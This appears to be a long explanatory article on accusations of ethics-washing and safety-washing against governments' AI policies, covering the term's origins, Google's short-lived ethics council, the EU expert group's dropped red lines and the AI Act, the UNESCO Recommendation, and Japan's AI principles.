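# Safety-washing and ethics-washing as charges against government AI policy

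## What it means to accuse a government of ethics-washing

Ethics-washing means using the language or institutions of ethics to look responsible while avoiding real limits on conduct. Critics first accused technology companies of it, saying they published AI principles and appointed ethics boards but carried on as before. Critics also accused governments, first over the European Commission's AI ethics guidelines of 2018–2019 and, by the autumn of 2026, over a White House accord. Safety-washing is the same charge applied to AI safety, where someone presents work, policy or progress as safety when it does little to reduce risk.

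### From hotel towels to AI

The vocabulary comes from environmental politics. Jay Westerveld, an environmentalist and then a student, coined "greenwashing" in a 1986 essay. *What Is Greenwashing?*, by the environmental group NRDC, recounts that on a visit to Fiji Westerveld had noticed a hotel asking guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake, which also saved the hotel money. The word plays on the older "whitewashing", and "ethics-washing" follows the same pattern. Harcourt describes ethics-washing in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* as a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor.

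The suffix "-washing" has since spread to many other terms. The publisher of *A Comprehensive Guide to Greenwashing Phenomena, Contexts, and Trends* advertises a list of 39 kinds of washing, including bluewashing, pinkwashing and blockchainwashing. A word used this broadly can easily become a general expression of distrust, so it helps to break the accusation into its parts.

An accusation of ethics-washing, like one of greenwashing, has three parts: a public claim, conduct that does not match it, and a benefit to the speaker from the gap. The Fijian hotel claimed to be helping the planet when it asked guests to reuse their towels, and it benefited from a smaller laundry bill. The mismatch is open to argument because reusing towels does save water, so the accusation depends on what else the hotel was or wasn't doing for the planet.

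In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) reviewed fifteen published definitions of ethics-washing and found that all of them involve a signal about ethics that does not sufficiently match the sender's behaviour or intentions. By these definitions, a firm that does harm but never advertises its virtue may be acting badly, but it isn't ethics-washing.

Some definitions treat the benefit to the speaker as part of the speaker's intentions, such as the wish for good publicity or the hope of heading off regulation. The benefit should be a separate element, because without it the charge is only that someone broke a promise, and people do that for many reasons, including incompetence. The handbook article *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies the benefit as keeping a good public image and continuing as before, and finds the practice among businesses,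 the military and "some public administrations".

### Whether the accused must mean to deceive

Sources disagree about whether "washing" has to be deliberate. The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, defines ethics-washing as "feigning ethical consideration" to improve how others see a person or organisation, which implies intent. The European Union's financial supervisors don't require intent for greenwashing. ESMA's *ESAs put forward common understanding of greenwashing and warn on risks* (2023) reports that they agreed to apply the word to sustainability claims that do not "clearly and fairly reflect" the firm or product behind them, and that misleading claims can be unintentional. This definition makes sense for a supervisor, because an investor who bought a misdescribed fund holds the wrong fund whether or not the error was deliberate.

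Biddle and colleagues also settle on a behavioural account. They do not deny that motives matter, but they ask how an outsider could know whether an organisation is serious, and outsiders can observe only its conduct.

Seele and Gatti (2017), in *Greenwashing Revisited*, have a different complaint about the stress on intent: the usual definitions leave no room for unjust allegations. On their view greenwashing comes into being only when somebody outside makes the accusation, and one of their four types is "false greenwashing". So the accuser can be wrong. Accusers can also overreach, and Schultz, Conti and Seele (2024), in *Digital ethicswashing*, describe a backlash in which critics come to see AI ethics as trivial and slide into "ethics bashing". (They date the prominence of the whole subject to 2019, when a member of the EU's own expert panel on AI ethics applied the word to the panel's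 work.)

The behavioural account is more usable for governments because a government has no single mind to inspect. The officials who draft an AI ethics code may believe every word of it, while the defence ministry has never read the draft. There may therefore be no answer to whether "the government" meant to deceive, but it is usually possible to establish whether its conduct matches the code, even if this takes years. Evidence that officials knew better makes the accusation more serious, but the accusation can stand without it.

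The same gap can also arise without deception. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argues that sincere ethical oversight can remain on paper but lose influence over decisions as competition speeds up. Review time shrinks, ethics teams become purely advisory, and responsibility is spread across legal, policy, security and product departments. Frimpong calls this "ethics suppression" and separates it from ethics-washing, which concerns the outward signal. The study rests on public documents and reports about four companies, so it can describe a pattern but cannot prove that competition caused it. It does not look at governments, though states also compete. Suppression and washing look very similar from outside, but they need different remedies because exposure may shame a deceiver but does little for an honest review office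 that nobody has to obey.

### Google's nine-day council

In June 2018 Google published its AI Principles. On 26 March 2019 Walker (2019) announced in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that eight outsiders would advise the company on hard cases under those principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former US deputy secretary of state William Burns and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They would meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. On 4 April the company added a note to the top of the announcement saying that it was ending the council, which could not function as intended "in the current environment". Piper (2019) reported in *Google cancels AI ethics board in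 response to outcry* that the council had collapsed over the choice of several members.

The public claim here is easy to find, and so is a possible benefit, since a panel of prominent names makes good publicity. The mismatch is harder to find, because the council lasted only nine days and left no body of advice for Google to follow or ignore. Biddle and colleagues therefore judge the council's design, using a test from organisation theory. Its members were unpaid outsiders who were to meet rarely, and Google's research teams were free to disregard their recommendations. Under the test, an office has power within an organisation if it helps the rest cope with uncertainty, if it is hard to replace, and if work elsewhere would soon stall without it. Google's council arguably failed at least the last condition, since the company could abolish it without significantly disturbing its research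 and development.

Other observers were kinder. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told KQED, in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, that company ethics efforts were overall "a positive step rather than a fig leaf", though the proof would come in implementation. One of the experts whom MIT Technology Review consulted after the cancellation thought such boards "at best provide insight and at worst cover". Both views leave the verdict to what happens after the announcement. Biddle and colleagues argue that a powerless ethics office is merely symbolic and a common route to ethics-washing, but does not prove the charge. Walker had presented the council as a complement to Google's internal governance. If that governance was stopping bad projects, the council was a symbolic addition to a working system, but outsiders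 had no good way to check.

Much of the industry's talk is about safety, and that changes what a critic has to show. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025. Only 16 of the articles used "ethics" or a related word. In 2024, "ethics" appeared 7 times and "safe" or "safety" 687 times. Word counts don't show whether the work behind the words reduces risk, which is what a charge of safety-washing disputes. An ethics claim fails when it places no limit on conduct, but a safety claim can fail even when capable people did honest work, for instance when a laboratory runs careful tests whose results never affect what it releases.

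### When the speaker is a government

Environmental critics already accuse governments, as well as companies, of greenwashing. Hatani (2022), in *Governments' Greenwashing and the Meaning of the "Fossil of the Day" Awards*, applies the term to governments in the context of unfulfilled climate pledges. Hemming, Campbell and Venketasubramanian (2022) make the fullest version of the argument in *State-sponsored Greenwash*, which accuses Australian governments of both greenwashing their own poor record on emissions and vouching for companies. A federal scheme called Climate Active certified firms, including some of the country's largest fossil-fuel emitters, as carbon neutral for offsetting part of their emissions, and the government then promoted them as "progressive climate leaders".

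Hemming and colleagues also explain how the government benefited. By accepting a gas company's claim to be "net zero", it could delay the politically painful phase-out of gas and make its own climate pledges less concrete by pointing to industry's ambitions. A company can polish its own image, but it cannot give its claims official approval. The three work for a think tank with a declared cause, and they infer the government's motive from who gained. Their evidence of a mismatch between pledges and results is stronger, because they could compare the pledges with emissions, which were rising across most of the economy. AI policy seldom has a comparable measure of results.

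A state has four roles in AI. It **regulates** the companies under its law. It **buys and uses** AI in tax offices, hospitals, police forces and armies. It **develops or funds** AI through public laboratories, research grants and industry subsidies. It is also a **rival** of other states, which gives it a security motive to keep or gain military and strategic advantage, or at least not to fall behind. Each role brings its own temptation. A regulator may want to avoid a fight with a large industry, a buyer wants cheap and fast administration, a funder wants national champions, and a rival does not want to give up anything its adversary will keep.

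The roles also overlap. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, cites work by Radu on national AI strategies in which public and private actors set priorities and oversight together. Such a government helps write rules for its own partners.

Suppose a government pledges that no machine will ever decide alone on a matter that seriously affects someone's life. As a regulator, it passes a law that gives every refused borrower the right to a human review, and in the first year it fines two banks for ignoring it. But its own welfare office buys a system that selects claimants for benefit cuts, and an official approves the cuts at one every twenty seconds. The borrower would rightly call the pledge real and the claimant would rightly call it a sham, so accusing "the government" of ethics-washing makes little sense until the accuser says which of its roles is in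 question.

### Soft law, binding constraints and self-binding

Many government statements about AI are soft law, meaning declarations, principles and codes that states endorse without a legal duty to follow them. The AI Principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are an example. Soft law isn't necessarily worthless. *Who Can Change Course?* cites research by Bareis and Katzenbach, who call national strategies "performative", meaning that the story a government tells about AI helps bring that kind of AI about. Officials who have to write "human-centred" on every document may start to ask what it requires of them. But *Who Can Change Course?* treats strategies as evidence of ambition and calls for further evidence before drawing conclusions about implementation, which seems right.

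A binding constraint is a rule that makes the bound party act differently from how it otherwise would, and that it cannot drop at will. A law can fail the first condition, since a statute that forbids something nobody planned to do changes no one's conduct. A principle that is not law can gain some force if a ministry writes it into contracts that a court will enforce. Google ended its AI ethics council with a note on a web page. A minister usually cannot repeal a statute that way, but a parliamentary majority can repeal it, so with states one has to ask whose will is meant and how much trouble the change would take.

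Self-binding means that a state limits its own conduct, not just that of the companies it regulates. In the invented example, fining the banks is not self-binding, but a rule that let a claimant go to court and stop the welfare office would be. The distinction is easy to lose in practice, because a government can pass a demanding AI law that contains hardly any self-binding, and its defenders will point to the law while its critics point to the police. A pledge by itself also reveals little, because whether it is cheap talk or a costly signal depends on what the government would lose by making or breaking it.

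Applying the definition above to governments and AI raises the question of what would count as a real constraint on a state. The constraint must be one the state cannot drop at will, but a state makes and unmakes its own laws. States also keep secrets, so outsiders may be unable to see whether a state's conduct has changed. And because states fear rivals, they may have reasons a company would not have for abandoning a limit.

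It is also unclear whether a charge built for companies fits a government. When Australia's competition regulator set out to pursue greenwashing, it defined the practice, in wording quoted by Hemming and colleagues, as promoting false green credentials "to capitalise on these consumer preferences". That definition assumes a seller, a customer and a regulator with authority over the seller. Citizens cannot switch governments the way customers switch sellers, and in most matters no regulator has authority over a government. One could conclude that the accusation is a category mistake, or equally that it matters more against a government than against a company, because so few other checks are available.

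## The first accusations, against the European Commission, 2018 to 2019

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the word "ethics-washing" famous in April 2019, but it was already in print. He usually gets credit for inventing it. You On AI's online glossary entry *Ethics Washing*, for example, states that he coined it after watching the work of the European Commission's expert group on AI from the inside. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, had used it in a chapter subtitle and credited it in a footnote to Chris Marsden, a scholar of internet law, for a talk in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. Somebody may have used it before that.

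Wagner's chapter also shows that public bodies were among the first targets. Its two main examples are the AI company Google DeepMind and, under the heading "Case in point", the European Commission, the executive body that proposes EU laws. The Commission is an unusual target because, unlike a company that publishes principles, it could have proposed a law instead.

### Wagner's argument about the Commission

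Wagner complained that policymakers agreed something had to be done about new technology but did not know what, and that ethics offered them an easy alternative to regulation. In the DeepMind example, a member of the company's ethics team repeatedly stressed on a conference panel that the company behaved ethically, and blamed the British government for a scandal over the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

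In 2018 the European Commission announced that it would draft AI ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and would also build on a statement by its advisory body on ethics, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. Wagner first objected to this plan by asking why, if the Charter was the basis, the Commission did not just call for it to be implemented in digital technology.

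Wagner then looked at which rights made it into the guidelines. The advisory body's principles kept human dignity, added sustainability, and left out freedom of assembly and cultural rights. (Sustainability is a poor example of an addition, because Article 37 of the Charter mentions sustainable development. The omission of freedom of assembly is more serious, since AI can pick out faces in a crowd.) The principles therefore cover only some of the rights, and nobody has to follow them. The Commission threatened stricter regulation but did not specify when that would happen or what the law would look like.

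Wagner called the result "potential fundamental rights". Nobody can claim them yet, and people have no legal recourse when they are violated. They exist in what political scientists call the shadow of hierarchy, where a voluntary arrangement depends on the threat that an authority will legislate. If the Commission legislates only once the voluntary approach has visibly failed, people's rights must first be violated often and publicly. Wagner pointed out the absurd consequence that anyone who wanted the guidelines to become law would have a reason to break them often.

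One can object that the Charter remained law after the Commission ordered the guidelines. It already bound the EU's institutions, and national governments whenever they applied EU law, and a citizen could still rely on it in court against them. Wagner's point is stronger for private companies, because the Charter's rights mostly need a further statute before a court will enforce them against a company. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is such a statute, and Wagner praised it as the stronger approach. The guidelines therefore put only a future AI statute at risk, and the harm depends on whether that statute would otherwise have come sooner.

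Wagner did not reject ethical frameworks as such. The chapter separates "thick" ones, which deserve to be taken seriously, from "thin" ones, and gives six minimum criteria for a thick framework:

1. It engages all relevant stakeholders early and regularly.
2. It provides for independent outside oversight, which need not be public.
3. It has transparent procedures that show why its authors took each decision.
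4. It has a stable list of standards, with a plausible justification for choosing some values and rights over others.
5. It does not let ethics substitute for fundamental rights or human rights.
6. It states clearly how its commitments relate to existing law, and in particular what happens when the two conflict.

Wagner judged that the Commission's guidelines failed many of these criteria, although they were then only planned. The group that wrote them soon produced a text.

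### The expert group and its red lines

The Commission gave the drafting to a High-Level Expert Group on AI with 52 members. Klöver and Fanta reconstructed the group's work in *No red lines* from interviews with some of them. Twenty-three members came from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, and lobby associations brought industry's share to 26, or half. Ten members represented consumer protection and civil rights organisations, only four were experts in ethics, and none was an academic expert on data protection. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, said the software company SAP was represented three times: one of its AI experts was a member, it belonged to a lobby association with a seat, and the group's chairman sat on SAP's supervisory board.

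Metzinger, one of the four ethicists, told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops they had a list that included:

- research on autonomous weapons
- the scoring of citizens, as in China
- automated identification of people by face recognition
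- AI systems that operate in disguise, so that people do not know they are dealing with a machine.

The list lost its force over successive versions of the text. Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* reported that a leaked early draft had a section of "Red Lines" for uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". On 18 December 2018 the High-Level Expert Group on AI published its official draft, *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which listed the same four subjects as "critical concerns", along with longer-term risks and a note that members had not agreed on how far these were concerns at all. Klöver and Fanta report that the final version of April 2019 dropped the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" and described "tensions" between principles that people should weigh and document. The final guidelines still named the tracking of individuals, secret scoring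 and lethal autonomous weapons among the risks of AI, according to Legal Futures' *Ethical impacts from AI "unimaginable", says EU think tank*.

Metzinger blamed the industry members, who he said pressed throughout for the term's removal. Pachl said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, made sure it was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. The drafts confirm that the wording changed, but the only evidence of who changed it comes from members who lost the argument. Industry pressure doesn't explain the cuts to a section that Metzinger and others had written on long-term risks, such as machines that become conscious or escape human control. That section shrank to a footnote after the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who later joined Google's nine-day council, threatened to leave the group if those concerns stayed in.

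The published draft does better on Wagner's criteria than the history might suggest. The group held a public consultation, insisted that the guidelines were no substitute for regulation, and wrote that following them did not replace compliance with the law. That covers the fifth criterion on paper and at least part of the sixth. However, the guidelines had no outside overseer, only a plan for organisations to endorse them voluntarily. The list of standards was not stable either, since the group warned that it might shorten the list of concerns. The group was only partly transparent, because it admitted its disagreements in print, but the public learned who had wanted what only because members talked to journalists.

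Metzinger criticised the guidelines in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an op-ed for the newspaper *Tagesspiegel*, as soon as the Commission presented them in April 2019. The extracts that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished call the guidelines lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague. Metzinger also thought their central phrase, "trustworthy AI", was nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy, and a dishonest government with reliable AI would be better at behaving badly. Metzinger saw the ethics debate as an elegant public decoration for an investment strategy. Haggstrom (2019) shared the disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, having worked with Metzinger on passages that were left out of the final text.

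Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that politicians, like companies, sometimes cultivated a theatre of ethics as a substitute for regulation. The two journalists added German examples, including a Data Ethics Commission set up by two federal ministries and a Digital Council that advised the government.

Metzinger nevertheless thought the guidelines were the best text on the subject anywhere, and said so repeatedly, in the op-ed, to journalists and at the European Parliament. This is consistent with his criticism, since a document may be better than anything in China or the United States and still bind nobody. He wanted binding, enforceable rules with full democratic legitimacy. His praise also makes the accusation more credible, because it shows he was not dismissing the whole project.

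The Commission's benefit is the easiest part of the charge to establish, because the expert group wrote in its draft that ethics should help to "develop a unique brand of AI" and make Europe a leader in the field. Metzinger called the basic European idea exactly right in an interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021), saying that if people cannot trust technology from the United States and China, ethically trustworthy technology could be Europe's selling point. The complaint was that Europe was advertising trustworthy AI before it had made any.

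### Whether ethics delayed the law

In slides from March 2019, which the European Parliament published, Metzinger defined ethics-washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Times Higher Education reported that Metzinger gave university leaders much the same definition, but applied it to technology companies. This definition is narrower than the one used so far because it specifies one benefit. It also implies a testable prediction, that law will come late or not at all where ethics-washing succeeds.

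There is direct evidence that the ethics guidelines caused a small delay in work on regulation. The same expert group also had to advise the Commission on regulation and investment, and Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl were jointly responsible for drafting that advice. Klöver and Fanta report that the group stopped discussing law in November 2018 because it feared the guidelines would not be ready in time, and that this work was still on hold when the guidelines appeared about five months later, in April 2019. The group had promised the advice for May 2019 and delivered it in June.

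The June document brought back one of the dropped red lines. *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, by ALLAI, whose founders sat in the group, lists a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals first among its highlights. In *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, the digital rights group Access Now welcomed the proposed ban and the call for stronger limits on biometrics, but complained that the overriding aim was to get AI into use as fast as possible. According to Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019), Metzinger and Access Now's member of the group, Fanny Hidvegi, publicly condemned the report.

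In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper that set out options for an AI law. Two months later, in the Tagesspiegel Background article *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Metzinger and a fellow member, Mark Coeckelbergh, praised its plan to assess risky systems before companies could sell them in Europe. But the Commission had not waited for the group's final results, and members had to read about the White Paper in the press. They concluded that the ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf". The White Paper also left out autonomous weapons, although the European Parliament had voted by 566 to 47 in 2018 for talks on a treaty to ban them.

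The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in June 2024. Article 5 contains its outright prohibitions. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that the original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. They cover some of the four red lines of 2018 much more fully than others.

| Red line of 2018 | Closest rule in the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
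|---|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | Article 5 ban on social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment | In force since February 2025 |
| Automated identification by face recognition | Article 5 ban on live identification for police purposes in public places, with exceptions | Ban in force since February 2025; rules for permitted biometric systems postponed to December 2027 |
| AI in disguise | Article 50 duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI | In force since August 2026 |
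| Autonomous weapons | None | Outside the Act, which excludes defence and national security |

The ban on scoring in Article 5 goes further than the draft of December 2018, which focused mainly on public authorities, because it also covers private firms. It forbids scores only when they lead to bad treatment that is disproportionate to the person's behaviour or unrelated to the setting the data came from.

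The face recognition ban is much narrower than the red line. It covers only live identification for law enforcement in places open to the public, and it has exceptions where the police strictly need the system for a listed purpose, such as finding abduction victims. Police use of face recognition on recorded footage falls under the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which allow it on conditions. Article 5 also bans building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras, which the published draft had not mentioned.

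On disguised AI, the group had asked that people should always know, or be able to find out, whether they were dealing with a machine. The duty in Article 50 comes close to that and applies from 2 August 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It only requires disclosure, so a chatbot that announces itself is lawful. Article 5, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, prohibits a manipulative or deceptive technique only if it materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

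Europe has since tightened the Act in some ways and loosened it in others. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two prohibitions to the original eight. They cover AI systems that produce realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies that breach them can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

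The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, which account for much of the Act's practical effect. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. Rules for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months late. Rules for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year late. The official reason is that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment also weakened a duty already in force. Companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they must take measures to support that understanding.

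The strongest version of the prediction was wrong. Ethics did not replace law in the EU, and the prohibitions now cover part of what the guidelines had reduced to concerns. It is harder to say whether ethics work delayed the law. Nearly six years passed between the guidelines and the first bans, but European legislation is slow anyway. The GDPR took more than six years from proposal to application, with no AI ethics guidelines before it. A new Commission and a pandemic also fell within the period, and there is no way to know how long the law would have taken without the guidelines. The five-month pause in 2018 and 2019 is solid evidence that ethics work displaced legal work inside one advisory group, but it does not show that the AI Act came five months late, since the Commission wrote its White Paper without waiting for the group.

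It is just as hard to show that the guidelines helped. The preamble to the AI Act refers to them, but this shows only that the drafters knew of them. The guidelines may have taught officials about the subject, or the public row over them may have made it embarrassing to stop at guidelines. In the second case, the critics would have helped prevent the outcome they predicted.

All four red lines lost their status in the same document at the same time, so the softening of the guidelines cannot explain why one became a ban, one a ban with exceptions, one a duty to inform, and one nothing. The outcomes fit the interests of states better. European governments gave up general citizen scoring, which Europeans associated with China, but they kept some face recognition for their police and made sure the law did not cover autonomous weapons. Four cases cannot prove this, and there are also legal reasons,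 because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. Still, the pattern gives some reason to think that industry lobbying, which Metzinger blamed, was not the main factor in which red lines became law.

Wagner's odder prediction, that a right would become binding only after enough people had violated it, proved more accurate in 2026. The regulation that added the ban on fake intimate images cites the "deployment and widespread use" of systems that make them as the reason for the ban. The images had already harmed the people they depicted before the ban was added.

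## Governments as authors of AI ethics, at UNESCO and in Japan, 2019 to 2021

*The emperor is naked* (Vică, Voinea and Uszkai, 2021) finds an unstated assumption behind much of the criticism of company ethics, that states should take the lead if companies can't be trusted to limit themselves. The three researchers, based in Bucharest, doubted that states would do any better. One of them took part as an expert when government experts met online from 26 to 30 April 2021 to negotiate a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture.

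### The April meeting at UNESCO

A group of 24 independent experts had written the first draft in 2020. By April 2021 the draft had a preamble and 141 paragraphs, and governments had sent in almost 1,000 pages of comments and amendments. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records about 300 participants from 102 member states across the April session and a second in June. The United States, which had left UNESCO, attended only as an observer.

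Vică and colleagues measured the April session against discourse ethics, a theory of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in which a moral conclusion gets its authority from the fairness of the argument that led to it. They applied five conditions:

1. Everyone uses words in the same sense. This failed, because delegates meant different things by terms such as "universal" and "gender equality".
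2. Nobody rules out a relevant argument. This failed too.
3. Only the strength of an argument counts, and not the speaker's rhetorical skill. This failed, and it also explains the failure of the second condition, since some arguments dropped out only because other experts were more persuasive.
4. Everyone wants to find the best argument. This failed, and the three thought it the most serious failure.
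5. Nobody is excluded. The meeting met this condition for those present, though some states were absent.

The fourth condition failed because many of the experts were lawyers, activists or diplomats whom governments had appointed to advance values that suited their policies. According to Vică and colleagues, they blocked or supported positions out of political expediency. UNESCO's rules also required consensus, which favors wording that nobody objects to.

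The delegates spent nearly a whole day on paragraph 11 of the draft. It stated that in practice there were "inevitable trade-offs" among the document's values, and that people would have to choose which to put first without compromising the others, especially human rights. This came close to contradicting itself, since trading one value for another normally means compromising one of them. The delegates also understood "trade-off" differently. An economist uses the word for any choice with a downside, but a human rights lawyer may hear permission to give up a right in exchange for something else.

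On 28 April the delegates argued about where the document's norms should come from. Some insisted that human rights law should be the only universal source. Others replied that ethics could cover areas that the law did not, and some participants called that reply "ethics washing". One observer said the Recommendation so far had "nothing to add to the current legal framework". An ethicist wrote in the chat, "I understand that ethics is out of the scope of this discussion". Participants in a meeting of governments were now making the charge that Wagner had made against the European Commission, of offering ethics where legal rights already existed.

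### Moral diplomacy

Vică and colleagues nevertheless think "ethics washing" is the wrong term, because people who use it assume that it is bad in itself for a company to avoid regulation, without asking whether governments are any good at regulating a complex, changing technology. They prefer "moral diplomacy", the use of moral language by states, international organisations and companies to protect and advance forms of technology that serve their economic or political interests. The phrase comes from the US president Woodrow Wilson, who used moral diplomacy against governments hostile to American interests.

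On this account, a government can gain from ethics talk even when it is not trying to avoid a law. Politicians in a rich democracy can show voters that they care about responsible AI, while other governments can show the world that they reject Western morality. Vică and colleagues name three notable products of moral diplomacy: the OECD's AI principles of May 2019, the EU guidelines and the UNESCO text. They expect each to create a "moral bureaucracy" of officials who interpret the document and make decisions based on it.

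"Moral diplomacy" fits states better than "ethics-washing" does, but it is hard to see what would count as evidence against the term, since any moral text that governments negotiate would qualify. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was also a non-binding text that diplomats bargained over, and it later became a foundation of binding treaties. Some of the UNESCO delegates who distrusted ethics held up the Declaration as the standard. Unlike a charge of washing, "moral diplomacy" describes only how a text came about, not whether anyone follows it.

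Failing the five conditions proves little by itself, because hardly any parliament would pass them. As with Metzinger in Brussels, some of the evidence comes from a participant whose discipline lost the argument. Unlike in the Brussels case, anyone can check what the delegates said, because UNESCO streamed the April session and left the recording online. But the fourth condition is about motives, which the recording doesn't show.

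### How the text changed after April

The April session covered "only a very small part" of the draft, according to UNESCO's report. In the weeks before the June session, 130 experts from 70 countries spent more than 40 hours on another 108 paragraphs and over 300 amendments. The General Conference, the assembly of member states, adopted the resulting text on 23 November 2021. Several parts of it are better than the April quarrels would suggest.

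Paragraph 11 of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) replaces the earlier "inevitable trade-offs" with "tensions" that may arise. It also requires any limit on human rights to have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. The official report does not list paragraph 11 among those left open in April, so the wording probably dates from the day that Vică and colleagues found so dispiriting.

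The talks also clarified how ethics related to law. Delegates insisted on ranking human rights law as the most important source, with ethics as guidance on fast-moving technology. After the April session, Global Partners Digital (2021), an advocacy group that followed the talks, had complained that the draft left this relation unclear. Its August assessment, *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), found that ethics now mostly supplemented human rights and did not replace them. The group still objected to undefined terms such as "ethical values" and "just" societies. It also wanted firmer wording than "as a rule" in the provision that life and death decisions should not go to AI systems.

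Paragraph 26 states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Paragraph 4 addresses member states "both as AI actors" and as regulators. As written, the Recommendation covers a state's own police and intelligence services as well as the companies under its law, which makes it broader than most corporate principles and many AI statutes.

The delegates made sure that no state would have to follow UNESCO's text. Russia proposed adding that states apply it "on a voluntary basis". Several governments thought this was already obvious, but everyone accepted the addition. Delegates also specified that UNESCO would help only "interested" member states to assess themselves. Some governments wanted to keep to the rights listed in the Universal Declaration, so delegates stopped using the word "rights" for access to information and for being told about algorithmic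 processing.

The official report almost explicitly links the text's strong wording to its weak force. In the last discussion, on the role of business, delegates agreed not to weaken the text much more because it was non-binding and they had just added "voluntary basis" to the previous paragraph. This is stronger support for Vică and colleagues than the April evidence, although it comes from UNESCO itself, which had an interest in presenting the negotiation as a success.

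### What states have done with the Recommendation

The most visible follow-up has been UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, a questionnaire-like review of how prepared a country is to carry out the Recommendation. UNESCO usually conducts the review with the country's own government. In India it worked with the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, and consulted more than 600 people, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). In El Salvador it worked with the national AI agency, and Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* reported that the country's legal framework was rated strong.

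A government that helps to assess itself may well get a favourable assessment, but the reports do contain criticism. OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) notes in its summary that Cambodia has no finalised national AI strategy. The larger problem is what the reviews measure. India's review covered governance, the workforce and infrastructure. A country could do well on all three and still run a system of mass surveillance, and its strengths in these areas might make that system more efficient.

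The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) nonetheless took the reviews as a sign of progress on the Recommendation in its 2025 annual index, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, and CAIDP (2026) reported that an increasing number of countries were implementing it in this way. But the reviews assess whether a country is ready to implement the Recommendation, so counting them as implementation is questionable. The 2025 index, which covers 80 countries, is more cautious elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *Key findings from the artificial intelligence and democracy values index*, on that edition, names the pace of implementation and enforcement as the main remaining challenge.

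*Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, a larger comparison of 135 countries by the Global Center on AI Governance, is more critical. It reports that laws, strategies and global commitments are spreading faster than the institutions and enforcement tools that protect human rights. It also finds that governments are still failing to prevent unacceptable uses of AI such as surveillance, which paragraph 26 covers. These findings are what one would expect if most governments had endorsed paragraph 26 and then carried on as before, but they don't show that any particular government ignored the Recommendation.

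### Japan and Society 5.0

A government could blame a weak UNESCO text on the hundred other governments involved, but Japan's government wrote its own principles. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (Wright, 2023) traces the development of those principles from 2014 to 2023 through official reports and policy documents. It also draws on interviews of about an hour each that Wright conducted in 2021 with three members of the expert committees that drafted them.

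In 2017 a conference under Japan's communications ministry published draft guidelines for AI research and warned that it was "NOT appropriate" to treat them as a step towards regulation. In March 2019 a council in the Cabinet Office consolidated this and later work into the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which cover matters such as privacy, security, fair competition and transparency. The principles belong to the government's vision of Society 5.0, which is meant to follow the hunter-gatherer, agricultural, industrial and information societies and to solve social problems by joining cyberspace to the physical world. The council also called for an "AI-Ready Society", in which people and institutions adapt to get the most from AI.

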